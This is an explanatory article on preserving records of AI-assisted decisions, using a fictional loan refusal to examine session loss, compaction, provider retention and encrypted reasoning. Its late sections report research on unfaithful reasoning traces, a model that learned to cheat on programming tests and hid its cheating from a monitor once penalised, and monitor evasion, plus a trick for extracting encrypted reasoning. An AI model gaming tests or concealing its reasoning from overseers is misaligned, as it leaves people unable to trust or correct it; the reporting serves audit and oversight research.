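# Keeping records of AI decisions through session resets, model updates and system failures

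## What an AI decision record is and what can destroy it

An AI decision record is a stored account of one decision that an AI model made or helped to make. It holds what the model received, what it produced, what happened as a result, and which versions of everything were in use. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now take part in decisions in lending, hiring, medical paperwork and public services. Unless other software stores a model's inputs and outputs, both usually vanish, and the person affected may not ask about them for years. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes auditability a principle for autonomous systems, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify decisions both as they happen and afterwards.

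### A loan refusal

Everything in this example is fictional except the model. On 3 November 2026 a woman applies online for a loan. The lender's software reads her form, fetches her credit report, adds the lending policy and sends all of it to gpt-5-2025-08-07, a model that OpenAI runs on its own computers. The reply is a recommendation to refuse the loan. A loan officer clicks "confirm", the software writes "refused" into the loan database, and the lender sends her a letter.

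In May 2028 she challenges the refusal in court. She suspects that her credit report listed a debt belonging to somebody else, which the credit bureau has since removed. The report that the lender could fetch in 2028 is therefore no guide to the one it used in 2026. She and the court want to know:

- What did the model receive?
- Which model was it?
- What did it answer?
- Why did the lender refuse her?
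- Who approved the refusal?
- Has anyone changed the file since?

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, as Brandes (2026) notes in *Record Sufficiency*.

The lender probably has partial answers to most of these questions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imagined case much like hers, in which a bank's mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. The bank's investigators need the model version that was live that day, the prompt templates, the generation settings, the approvals behind the deployment and any emergency fixes. In many current deployments, according to the paper, that material is scattered across experiment trackers, build logs, configuration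 files and email threads. Somebody then has to work out which records relate to a particular customer on a particular afternoon.

### The machinery, briefly

The lender is the operator, the organisation that uses the model and is accountable for the result. OpenAI is the provider, which runs the model and sells access to it. The lender sends text to OpenAI over a network and gets text back, but never holds a copy of the model.

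A language model works on tokens, chunks of text roughly the size of a short word, which the software turns into numbers. The model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine its output for a given input, and ordinary use does not change them. Running the model on an input is called inference. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines the context as the sequence of tokens that goes into one run, and the context window as the hard limit on its length. The applicant's credit report can affect the answer only if a program has put its text into the context.

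An agent is a model connected to tools. The surrounding program gives the model a list of operations, and the model outputs the name of one along with its details, such as which applicant's credit report to fetch. The program then carries out the operation and adds the result to the context for the model's next run. A dated name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 refers to a snapshot, a fixed version of the model. The shorter name gpt-5 is an alias, which the provider can point to a different snapshot.

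A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. Changing one character of the refusal letter produces a completely different hash, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second letter with the same hash. A digital signature ties a hash to a key. The signer computes the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those bytes. The signature establishes nothing else, and both people and machines can sign false statements.

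### Logs, transcripts and explanations

Nearly all business software already keeps logs, but these are poorly suited to settling a dispute over a lender's AI decisions. Engineers keep debugging logs to find faults. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) points out that the usual tools assume the logs can be edited and that a single party both writes and reads them. This works when the operator is looking for its own bug, but much less well when the operator is a defendant, because it could have altered the logs it offers as evidence.

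Debugging logs also lack detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. In the paper's terms, the action is covered but not recoverable. In the loan example, the equivalent would be a line reading "credit report fetched, 14:02", which shows that there was a report but not what it said about the disputed debt. Nian and colleagues also prove that if checking a policy requires a certain field and no relevant entry contains it, the check is undecidable, however many other events the log holds.

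An audit log is more careful, giving a chronological list of who did what and when. But its entries are still events, whereas a decision record gathers everything that bears on one decision. According to TechTarget, a trade publication, an audit trail can show that someone approved a step, but a decision trail must also show what evidence was available, what the AI selected or summarised from it, and what the reviewer actually saw. The meaning of the loan officer's click at 14:06 depends on whether her screen displayed the full credit report or a two-line summary. The design in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) produces one record per decision that includes the policy clauses behind the outcome, so an auditor can trace a disputed decision to a particular clause.

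*Brain API* (2026) tests whether six questions that an auditor might ask can be answered from a record alone. Its own decision record was enough to answer all six, while the log of a conventional checker, which accepts or rejects one proposed action at a time, was enough for two. But the test's designers chose the questions, and two of them concern rejected alternatives, which such a checker never receives, so the score is more an illustration of the difference between the records than a measurement of it.

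Brandes argues that an ordinary event log is enough when mechanically applying an agreed rule settles the matter, as when an applicant is turned away for being under age. Other decisions, which usually include judgments of creditworthiness, need a fuller record. A reader who has only that record and the items it cites should be able to explain the outcome, see how far it may be relied on, re-derive it (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. The record must also be true. Practice falls well short of this even where a law prescribes the contents. Brandes examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed under the EU's Digital Services Act after restricting content or accounts, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements, with Brandes checking the coding.

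A chat transcript comes closer to what the model received, but it typically holds only the messages that a person could see. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026), which describes coding assistants, reports that each call sends the model the operator's standing instructions, the tool definitions, and the whole message history with tool results. If the lending policy was in the standing instructions, the transcript lacks the rule that the lender applied. A memory feature is even less complete as a record of what the model received, because it stores notes for the agent to use in later sessions, and the software may condense or overwrite them.

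By 2028 the session is long gone, and a model asked to explain the refusal would compose a plausible answer from whatever text it received with the question. Even accounts written at the end of the job, with the work still in the context, are sparse. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing reports with the logged actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. A report referred to about one action in eleven, and a reader with only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the log. These are omissions, which any summary has. The study also tried to measure how many of the reports' claims were false, but that measure failed its check against hand labelling, and the paper draws no conclusion from it.

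Courts distrust late explanations for a different reason. In American administrative law, as Brandes recounts, judges review an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may elaborate on those grounds later but may not add new ones. The rule binds public agencies, not private lenders, but the problem behind it is general, because a reader cannot tell whether an explanation written in 2028 is accurate or merely convenient.

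### What can destroy the evidence

The most common threat is that the session ends. According to *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, the client program assembles the context from scratch for every call, and nothing persists at the inference layer between calls, so only text holds together a session that feels continuous. If the lender's software discards that text and the provider has no copy, the court cannot learn what the model received or what it answered beyond the word "refused".

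OpenAI has scheduled the model the lender used, gpt-5-2025-08-07, for shutdown on 11 December 2026, 38 days after the refusal. The court will then lose one way of investigating the reasons for the refusal. If the lender recorded only the model's alias, the court also cannot establish which model was used.

System failures can also leave a decision without a record. Suppose the power fails after the software has written "refused" into the loan database but before the recorder, the component that writes decision records, has saved its entry. The refusal stands, with no record of its grounds. A disk failure or a careless migration can destroy a saved entry months later. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) constructs a case in which a storage migration has destroyed an hour of approval logs, and no surviving record contains the approval that one email required. The right verdict there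 is "undecidable", since a person may well have given the approval. In the loan case, a similar loss leaves open what the model answered and who approved the refusal.

Finally, entries may be altered or omitted. An employee may tidy the file before a hearing, or an intruder or an agent with permission to edit files may change it. The software may also never record certain things. The court then cannot tell whether the file has changed since 2026, so it has reason to doubt every other answer it takes from the file.

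### Durability, integrity, completeness and truth

Zhao lists "our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that operators commonly make. The claim combines several properties, but in practice a record can have some without the others. For example, it can survive unaltered for decades even though it was wrong when it was written. A record is durable if it still exists and somebody can read it. It has integrity if nobody has altered it since it was written. It is complete if it leaves out nothing relevant, and true if it describes what happened.

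Engineers focus mostly on integrity, and operators easily mistake it for the other properties a record needs. In another of Zhao's constructed cases, an agent's log has valid signatures and a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. Every check passes, but the log lists three outgoing emails and the mail gateway's own log lists four.

No stronger seal would help, because the same log can result whether or not the agent left something out. Suppose the lender's agent fetched a single credit report on 3 November. Now suppose it instead fetched two, got conflicting results, and logged only the worse one. The log is identical in both cases, so a checker that reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. If it certifies the log as complete, it will be wrong in the second case. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who built a tamper-evident recorder, explicitly name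 completeness as a non-goal.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on working software. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding agent, and then made aider write a false record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. Omissions also happen unintentionally. SWE-agent, another coding agent, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, yet still looked orderly and complete.

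A court also cannot rely on a careful reader to notice that a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one deliberately subtle change to each of 115 records. The model that best distinguished altered from untouched copies flagged 49% of the altered ones and 5% of the untouched ones. Human readers, judging by majority vote in groups of three, flagged 37% and 10%.

Truth is the hardest of the four to establish because it depends on something outside the record. Brandes argues that any procedure that reads only the record gives the same result for a true record and a false one of the same form. Establishing truth requires either inspecting the cited items or consulting a second record made by a party the decider does not control. In the loan case, the credit bureau is such a party, if it kept a copy of the report it sent that day.

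An accurate record may still describe a bad decision, so Brandes separates the merits of a decision from the quality of its record. The distinction matters to the applicant because, if the model's input did include a debt that was not hers, an accurate record of the mistake is the best evidence she could have.

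## What is lost when a session ends

The lender's exchange with OpenAI on 3 November 2026 lasts seconds, and only text can outlast it. The evidence therefore depends on which programs keep that text, and most keep it only while it helps with the next answer.

### One request, step by step

The lender's software first joins everything the model needs into one sequence, say 10,000 tokens long, and sends it off.

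OpenAI's servers then run the whole sequence through the model's layers. In each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. To process a token with query q, the layer compares q with the key kᵢ of every token so far and gives token i a weight proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d), where d is the length of each list. It then adds up the values in those proportions. A debt listed near the top of the credit report can therefore affect a word that the model generates thousands of tokens later. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the server stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at every step.

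The model generates its reply one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one token and adds it to the sequence. The software normally discards the other probabilities, so a stored answer of "refuse" does not show how likely "approve" was at that point. The model also generates reasoning before its answer, but OpenAI returns this reasoning only in encrypted or summarised form.

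Once the reply is complete, the server can clear the cache, which frees a lot of memory. OpenAI does not publish the dimensions of its models, but a hypothetical model with 80 layers, each storing 2,048 numbers per token at two bytes per number, would need about 3.3 gigabytes to cache the lender's request. The text itself would fit in about 40 kilobytes. OpenAI may hold encrypted keys and values for up to 24 hours, for reuse when a later request begins with the same text.

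Losing the cache does the applicant very little harm. A human reader couldn't interpret its numbers, and anyone with the same text and weights could recompute them, apart from small rounding differences. Losing the text would do more harm, because nobody can recompute it.

Suppose at 14:10 the loan officer asks the software whether the applicant would qualify for a smaller loan. If the software sends only that question, the model receives a dozen words about an unidentified person. Each request is "independent and stateless", according to OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state*, so the software has to send the form, the report, the policy and the first answer again.

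OpenAI also lets the software send the new question with the identifier of the previous response. OpenAI's servers then fetch the earlier text and put it before the question. The model still processes all the text afresh, and OpenAI bills the earlier text as input each time. Instructions sent in the request's separate instructions field, however, apply only to that request. If the lending policy was in that field and the software does not send it again, the model answers the officer's second question without the policy, even though both answers appear in the same conversation on her screen.

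An agent makes a new request after each round of tool use, so the repetition adds up quickly. In *Automatic context compaction*, a tutorial for developers using Anthropic's Claude models, Navid (2025) ran an agent through five customer-service tickets, which took 17 requests. The first request contained 1,732 tokens of input and the last contained 10,642. The total for all 17 was 109,269, most of it the same text sent repeatedly. In a session like this one, the last request and its reply form a nearly complete record of the session. In longer sessions, they don't, because the software starts removing content.

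### What drops out of a long session

The context window covers the input, the reasoning and the answer together. When a conversation outgrows it, the request under OpenAI's default setting fails with an error, which is inconvenient but makes the problem visible. If the developer has chosen automatic truncation, OpenAI's servers drop items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits.

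The applicant's own request is far too short for automatic truncation to affect it. But if the lender had worked through a whole day's applications in one long session, with the lending policy in the first message, truncation would have removed the policy first. Because OpenAI truncates the text after the lender sends it, the lender's saved copy of the request would include a policy that the model never received.

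Reconstructing the real input afterwards requires knowing the truncation rule in force that day, and the rule has changed. *Documentation issues*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an earlier version that dropped items from the middle of the conversation. The actual behaviour may also differ from the stated rule. In another forum post, *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a developer reports that the automatic setting cut anything above about 75,000 tokens down to about 72,000, well below the models' limits. This is one person's unconfirmed report, but it is a reason to record the token count that the provider returns with each reply and compare it with what the software sent.

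Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a more selective kind of removal, in which the company's servers can clear old tool results or the model's earlier thinking before the prompt reaches the model. A lending agent would typically receive a credit report as a tool result, so the servers could clear the report from the model's input hours before the session ended, while the operator's copy of the conversation still contained it.

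Compaction replaces the older part of a conversation with a shorter version. Both companies offer it, but they return very different output.

When OpenAI compacts a conversation, it returns an encrypted item that it describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The operator's software sends this item back with later requests, and the model continues from it. If a developer gave the agent a new tool partway through, automatic compaction also stores the tool's description in the item. Some earlier messages may remain readable alongside it. But for the compacted part, an operator that saved every byte it sent still could not show a court what the model was working from. If it kept the original messages, it could show what went into the compaction, but not what came out.

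OpenAI's guide also suggests that developers who resend the conversation themselves drop everything before the latest compaction item, because smaller requests are faster. This is sensible for a running application, but the operator's own software may then delete the last readable copy of the earlier conversation if nothing else has saved it.

Anthropic's *Compaction* describes how the model generates a summary when the input passes a threshold, 150,000 tokens by default. Anthropic's servers then ignore everything before the summary. The operator can read the summary to see what replaced the older text. It can also keep the original messages, since the servers will skip them if the software sends them again.

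Even a readable summary can omit details, because by default Anthropic instructs the model to include whatever would help it continue the task, such as the current state and the next steps. In the second run in Navid's tutorial, the agent handled five tickets with compaction switched on, at a deliberately low threshold of about 5,000 tokens, and compacted twice. The first summary gave the tracking number that one customer had reported as invalid, and named both the product another customer had ordered and the one they had received. The second summary omitted the number and described the mix-up only as "wrong item received". Neither summary was false, and the agent no longer needed the details, because it had finished both tickets.

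This is a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often compaction loses a given kind of fact. But the same loss could happen in the loan case. A first summary might include the disputed debt, its amount and the creditor. A second, made after the agent had moved on to other applicants, might contain only "refused, adverse credit history", without the details that the applicant's whole case is about.

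Anthropic lets operators replace the default compaction instructions, so a lender could ask for every debt and amount to be kept. In May 2026, Anthropic recommended compaction that its servers trigger at a threshold. By November, Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommended compaction on demand, in which the operator's software chooses the moment and can keep the most recent turns word for word. Both versions are still in beta. Software that saves the full text before asking for compaction loses no evidence to it.

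Software between the operator and the provider can hide even more. Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting programs such as code editors to agents, makes the readable summary optional in its compaction notices, so a program may receive only notice that compaction started and finished.

### How long the provider keeps a copy

If the lender saved nothing, OpenAI may still have a copy for a while. How long depends on which OpenAI service the lender's software used and on the "store" setting.

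| What OpenAI holds | How long it keeps it |
|---|---|
| Response object, default setting | 30 days, possibly longer |
| Response object, with "store" set to false | Not kept, apart from about 10 minutes for requests that run in the background |
| Conversation object and the items in it | Until somebody deletes them |
| Abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it |
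| Cached keys and values | Up to 24 hours |

A response object is OpenAI's stored copy of one reply, which the customer can look up in a dashboard or download. The June 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Conversation state* gave the same 30-day default storage period as the November edition. OpenAI's page on data storage gives the period as "at least 30 days", so 30 days is a minimum. Copies have sometimes lasted longer. The developer who started *Documentation issues* still had stored responses in the dashboard 80 days after the first one.

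In the loan case, under the default setting, the lender can count on the response being stored until 3 December 2026, about 17 months before the applicant goes to court and eight days before the model shuts down. If she had complained within a month of the refusal, an employee could have downloaded the response and put it in her file. By May 2028, the response would probably have been deleted.

A conversation object would have served her better. It is a container that software can reopen in later sessions, and the messages, tool calls and tool results in it have no 30-day limit. If the lender's software had used one, the credit report might still be on OpenAI's servers in 2028. The lender could have deleted the conversation at any time, and as the defendant it would have a motive. But deleting a conversation leaves its items in place, according to OpenAI's *Conversations*, so a court might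 still ask about individual items.

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs even when "store" is set to false. These logs can contain prompts and replies, but OpenAI keeps them to enforce its usage policies, so they are a poor place for a customer to look for old decisions. They also normally expire within 30 days, though a court order can change that.

Many lenders will want even less of their customers' data on another company's computers. Under zero data retention, which needs OpenAI's approval, OpenAI keeps prompts and replies out of its abuse-monitoring logs and treats "store" as false even when a request sets it to true. A lender that wants OpenAI to store its data in Europe must accept this or one of three other special arrangements. One of those three, modified abuse monitoring, keeps nearly all customer content out of the logs but leaves the 30-day storage of ordinary responses on. Two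 European lenders with similar-sounding privacy terms could therefore differ on whether an outside copy of a refusal ever existed.

Zero data retention has exceptions. Some features, such as conversation objects, still store data, and OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw the arrangement for particular models and customers after written notice. These exceptions don't help the applicant much, because they exist for safety monitoring and running the service, and a loan refusal is unlikely to attract attention for either reason.

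Anthropic also offers zero data retention. For customers who have it, Anthropic stores nothing sent through its compaction feature after returning the response. The compaction summary then exists only where the operator's software saves it.

Even a stated retention period does not guarantee access. The documentation for OpenAI's video-generation service gave customers 48 hours to download a finished video and set a further 30 days of storage for abuse monitoring. OpenAI closed the service on 24 September 2026 and now adds that neither period guaranteed downloads after the closure. A lender that relies on an old service's storage could lose access in the same way.

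A copy on the operator's own machines is not subject to the provider's deletion deadlines, but it may still be deleted automatically. Coding agents, for example, commonly write session transcripts to the developer's computer, and an operator who wants to rely on those files has to check whether the program deletes old ones by default.

### Memory features and resumed sessions

Many products let a user reopen an old session or let an agent carry facts from one session to the next. Neither feature necessarily provides a record, even though both make the past seem still available to the system.

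If the provider holds a session's text, whether the session can be resumed depends on how long the provider keeps it. When OpenAI's servers cannot find an earlier response in a continuing connection, OpenAI advises sending the full input again, which works only if the operator still has it. An operator that holds the text can also change it. OpenAI's guide includes sample code in which a developer writes a past conversation by hand, including the model's reply. This technique is legitimate, but a reply labelled as the model's in a reloaded session may be one that no model generated.

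The old messages in a resumed session might still be good evidence if the lender could show that nobody had altered them. An answer about the refusal generated in 2028 would be another explanation produced after the fact.

Memory features keep only selected notes, and sometimes the model selects them. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has an option that warns a model before compaction so that it can save content to memory first. The model then chooses what to keep based on what it will need to finish its task, before anyone has raised a dispute.

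Memory also conflicts with record-keeping at a deeper level, because a memory feature that works properly corrects its errors. Suppose the lender's assistant noted in November 2026 that the applicant had an unpaid debt, and the credit bureau later removed the debt because it was somebody else's. A good assistant would update its note, and the next officer would get the right answer. In May 2028 the memory would be accurate, but it would contain no sign of the debt that she believes led the lender to refuse her loan.

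## How much of a model's reasoning can be recorded, and whether it explains the decision

Operators of commercial models seldom receive the full reasoning trace, the text a model generates before its answer. Even a full trace can leave out what decided the answer, so it may not show why the lender refused the loan.

### What the operator receives

The services described in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's *Gemini thinking* all withhold the raw text of the model's reasoning. But an operator can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, so the operator's software receives every token.

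| Model | Readable reasoning | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, such as gpt-oss | Full text | Not needed |
| OpenAI's hosted models | Summary, if the request asks for one | If the request asks for it |
| Newer Claude models | Summary, if the request asks for one | With every block of reasoning |
| Gemini models | Summary, if the request asks for one | Always |

In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks developers who serve its open-weight model to return the raw reasoning unless a request excludes it. But OpenAI rules out doing the same for its own hosted models "for the time being".

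A hosted model's default response contains almost nothing about the reasoning. In an example from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a developer asks o4-mini for a joke. The response includes an identifier for the reasoning, an empty summary and a token count showing that 128 of the 148 output tokens were reasoning. If the lender's software used the default settings on 3 November, the lender has the same three kinds of information about the reasoning behind the refusal.

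A lender probably can't get more of the model's reasoning later. A developer reports in *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that a request for the encrypted reasoning behind a stored response failed with the error "Encrypted content cannot be requested for persisted responses." If that still holds, a lender that lets OpenAI store its responses gives up even the encrypted copy.

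Summaries are easier to get than the full reasoning, but Anthropic has a different model write them, and the model that did the reasoning never sees them. Operators pay for every token of the full reasoning, so they can tell from the bill how much text the summary replaced.

Reasoning summaries are sometimes empty. Google leaves the summary empty when the model has reasoned too little to summarise. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, one user lists an o3 response from August 2025 with 12 empty summaries and a GPT-5 response with one. The record should therefore note when a summary came back empty, or someone reading it in 2028 may suspect that somebody deleted the summary.

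A summary can also conflict with the answer it accompanies. Another forum thread, *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, reproduces a response in which a model had to introduce itself in under eight words. The summary ends with the model choosing "I'm ChatAPI: concise, helpful AI friend" as its final answer, but the actual answer was "I'm ChatAPI: your concise, helpful AI." Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model changed its wording at the last moment or the summariser got it wrong. The discrepancy is trivial here, but it would matter a great deal if a summary ended with a decision to approve a loan and the answer was a refusal.

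Providers also change how much of a model's reasoning they return. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a guide to Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary. An operator that upgraded may have an archive whose early entries are the model's own text and whose later entries are summaries. Unless each entry includes the model version, a reader may not notice the change.

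### Why an encrypted block may be useless later

A model can continue from its earlier reasoning if the operator's software sends the encrypted reasoning block back with the next request. The provider decrypts the block and adds the reasoning to the model's context. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI decrypts the block in memory and discards it after use, so the only lasting copy is the operator's.

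Operators can easily mistake these blocks for readable records. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking through the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his computer. He expected to find reasoning, but found a 600-character "signature" and no text. The signature contains the reasoning in encrypted form, and Anthropic's servers use it to check that Claude generated the block. It is not much like the digital signatures that a court's expert could check with a public key.

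Suppose the lender has kept such a block for the refusal, and in May 2028 the court appoints an expert to examine it. She can't read it, so she can only send it back to the provider in a new request, which can fail in several ways.

The model needed to read a block may be gone, as the lender's will be by 2028, and its successor may not be able to read the block. Under Anthropic's published rules, for example, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 can read blocks that either of them produced. If the operator sends one of these blocks to another Claude model, the request succeeds, but Anthropic's servers drop the block before it reaches the model.

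The expert may also have the wrong account. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, on four recent Claude models only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use that block. OpenAI has a similar check. In *Codex App*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent describes switching mid-session from a ChatGPT login to a separate paid key. OpenAI's servers then rejected the session's encrypted content because it belonged to a different organisation. A lender that has merged with a competitor or closed its account by 2028 could have the same problem with its own records.

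For some Claude models, Anthropic's servers also check that the operator's instructions, the tools and every message before the block are the same as when the model produced it. According to Anthropic, a block becomes invalid if, for example, an earlier message is reworded or links to a document that has since changed. A link to a credit report at a live web address could easily make a block invalid in this way.

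This check may also help with record-keeping, because if Anthropic's servers accept a block together with the lender's stored conversation, that is some evidence that nobody has edited the conversation since. But Anthropic built the check to stop distillation, where a company trains its own model on the outputs of somebody else's, and could change or withdraw the check at any time.

Even if the request passes every check, the expert gets a new answer from a model that has the old reasoning in its context, not the old reasoning itself. Anthropic introduced the check because users had been able to edit the conversation before a block to make Claude decrypt and print the block's contents. Several recent Claude models may also refuse a direct request to repeat their reasoning.

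The remaining way to read the block is through a court order requiring the provider to decrypt it, which works only if the provider still has the key. The block takes up little space, so it is worth keeping for that possibility, but the lender shouldn't count it as a record of the reasoning. However, Anthropic warns that reasoning can contain private information that is invisible to anyone inspecting a transcript, so a lender that archives blocks may be storing personal data it can't search or correct.

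### Asking the model afterwards

The loan officer could have asked the model "Why did you recommend refusal?" at 14:10, minutes after the decision. Its answer would have been clear and confident, but it would not have been a report of what had happened inside the model.

When OpenAI's software continues a conversation, it carries over the earlier inputs and answers but discards the reasoning between them. At 14:10 the model would have had the form, the credit report, the policy and its own recommendation, all of which the loan officer also had. It would have used these to compose reasons that fitted the recommendation, without access to its original reasoning. Newer Claude models keep earlier reasoning in the context, so they have more to work from.

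A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong even when it has all the information it needs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) shows this with the sum 36 + 59. The researchers built a more interpretable stand-in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, traced how internal features influenced one another during the calculation, and tested their findings by altering features in the model itself. They found that the model combined two parallel calculations to get 95. One estimated the rough size of the total, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5.

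The researchers then asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to explain addition from text written by people, and separately learned to do addition while being trained to predict the next token.

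The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One sum also can't show how often models misdescribe their own reasoning, but it does show that a sensible explanation attached to a correct answer is no evidence that the model followed it. A credit decision is far harder to check than a sum. If the model explained in 2028 that the applicant's income was too low for the loan, that might be a good reason under the lender's policy, but the disputed debt might still have decided the answer.

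### Testing whether traces are faithful

One advantage of a reasoning trace over a later explanation is that the model generates it before the answer, so the trace can affect the answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what led the model to that answer.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning explains its decision by adding something to the prompt that will influence the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. The method goes back at least to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), who arranged example questions so that the correct answer was always "A". Models of that period became more likely to answer "A" on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models reasoned step by step only because the prompt told them to, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

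Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they gave each model the same multiple-choice question twice, without and then with a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they treated the hint as the cause, correcting for switches expected by chance. They then counted how many of the reasoning traces in those cases acknowledged using the hint.

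"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" tested whether models' written reasoning mentions a hint in the prompt that they used to reach their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from China, in 39%. Both rates were lower on harder questions. Claude's reasoning traces averaged about 2,060 tokens when they left out the hint and about 1,440 when they mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking trace is no sign of a complete one.

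In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model in six environments where it could earn rewards by following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to do this in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six environments, it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of its reasoning traces.

These figures measure how often a trace omits one planted cause, so they don't show that three quarters of what a trace contains is false. The hints were also simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, examined harder tasks in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They found that when a task is so hard that a model has to work through it in text, the model has great difficulty keeping the important steps out of the trace.

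A loan decision involves both kinds of influence. The model probably had to write down some arithmetic to work out whether the applicant could afford the repayments, and that arithmetic would appear in the trace. A line reading "unpaid debt, 90 days overdue" needs no working, so it could have changed the answer without being mentioned in the trace, as a planted hint does.

Newer results vary widely between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a similar test on 12 open-weight models. The least faithful model acknowledged the hints in about 40% of cases and the most faithful in about 90%. A keyword count also found acknowledgements in about 87% of the reasoning traces but only 29% of the final answers. A lender that stores only the answer may therefore lose the model's only mention of an influence. With a hosted model, the lender often has no choice but to store only the answer.

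The percentages also depend on the method used to detect acknowledgements. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods to the same set of about 10,000 traces and got overall rates of 70%, 74% and 83%. Part of the gap between the 2025 and 2026 results may therefore come from the method rather than the models.

These studies don't directly give a rate for the lender's model, and the lender can't run the test properly because it would see only summaries. If a summary didn't mention the hint, the model might have left it out of the trace, or the summariser might have dropped it.

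### Whether to keep traces at all

Some designers of recording systems leave reasoning out on purpose. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built stores what they call the agent's intent, which is only the action the model proposed (the name of the tool and the details the model supplied). They exclude the reasoning behind the action because reasoning traces vary between providers and model versions, raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be covered by a provider contract that forbids logging them.

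The first reason is a good argument against building a system that depends on traces, such as one that automatically searches them for forbidden motives. It is a weaker argument against storing them, because a saved trace stays the same however much later models differ. Privacy is a real concern, but the lender already has to keep the credit report, which is at least as sensitive. A trace may add inferences about the applicant, such as a guess that she recently divorced. Those inferences are a risk if the file leaks, but she would also very much want to know about them if they contributed to the refusal.

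A provider's contract may forbid customers from recording the model's reasoning. More often, customers can't record it because the provider never sends the text.

The best evidence for keeping reasoning traces comes from cases where the actions alone are ambiguous. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model monitoring it caught about 60% of the main kinds of cheating when it saw only the actions, and about 95% when it could also read the reasoning. In some traces, the model openly stated its plan to cheat. An edit to a test file might be an honest repair or a trick, and the trace can help a reader tell which. Investigators of agent incidents in 2026 also turned to traces for this reason.

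In the same study, researchers penalised the model during training for writing about cheating, and it went on cheating but stopped mentioning it. How much a trace reveals therefore depends on how the provider trained the model, which the lender cannot control and may know little about.

Both sides are partly right about the loan case. A trace can't establish which model ran or who approved the refusal, and the lender needs the stored answer to show what the model recommended. The trace also can't show whether anyone has changed the file since, and anyone who edits the file could alter the trace too.

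The reasoning trace can help answer two of the court's questions. If the lender lost the credit report but kept a trace that contains a discussion of an overdue debt and the creditor's name, the model very probably received a report with that debt in it. The report itself would be far better evidence, because models sometimes misread or invent details.

The other question is why the lender refused, and the trace's contents are more useful for answering it than its omissions. If the model wrote that the debt put the applicant below the policy's threshold, she has a strong lead. Her lawyers know which entry to challenge, and they can ask the lender to test it by removing the debt and running the model again, if the model still exists. If the debt doesn't appear in the trace, the court shouldn't accept an argument from the lender that it played no part, because models in the hint experiments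 often used a hint without mentioning it.

The trace also covers only the model's part in the decision. The loan officer confirmed the refusal, and the trace does not record any reasons she may have had beyond the recommendation on her screen.

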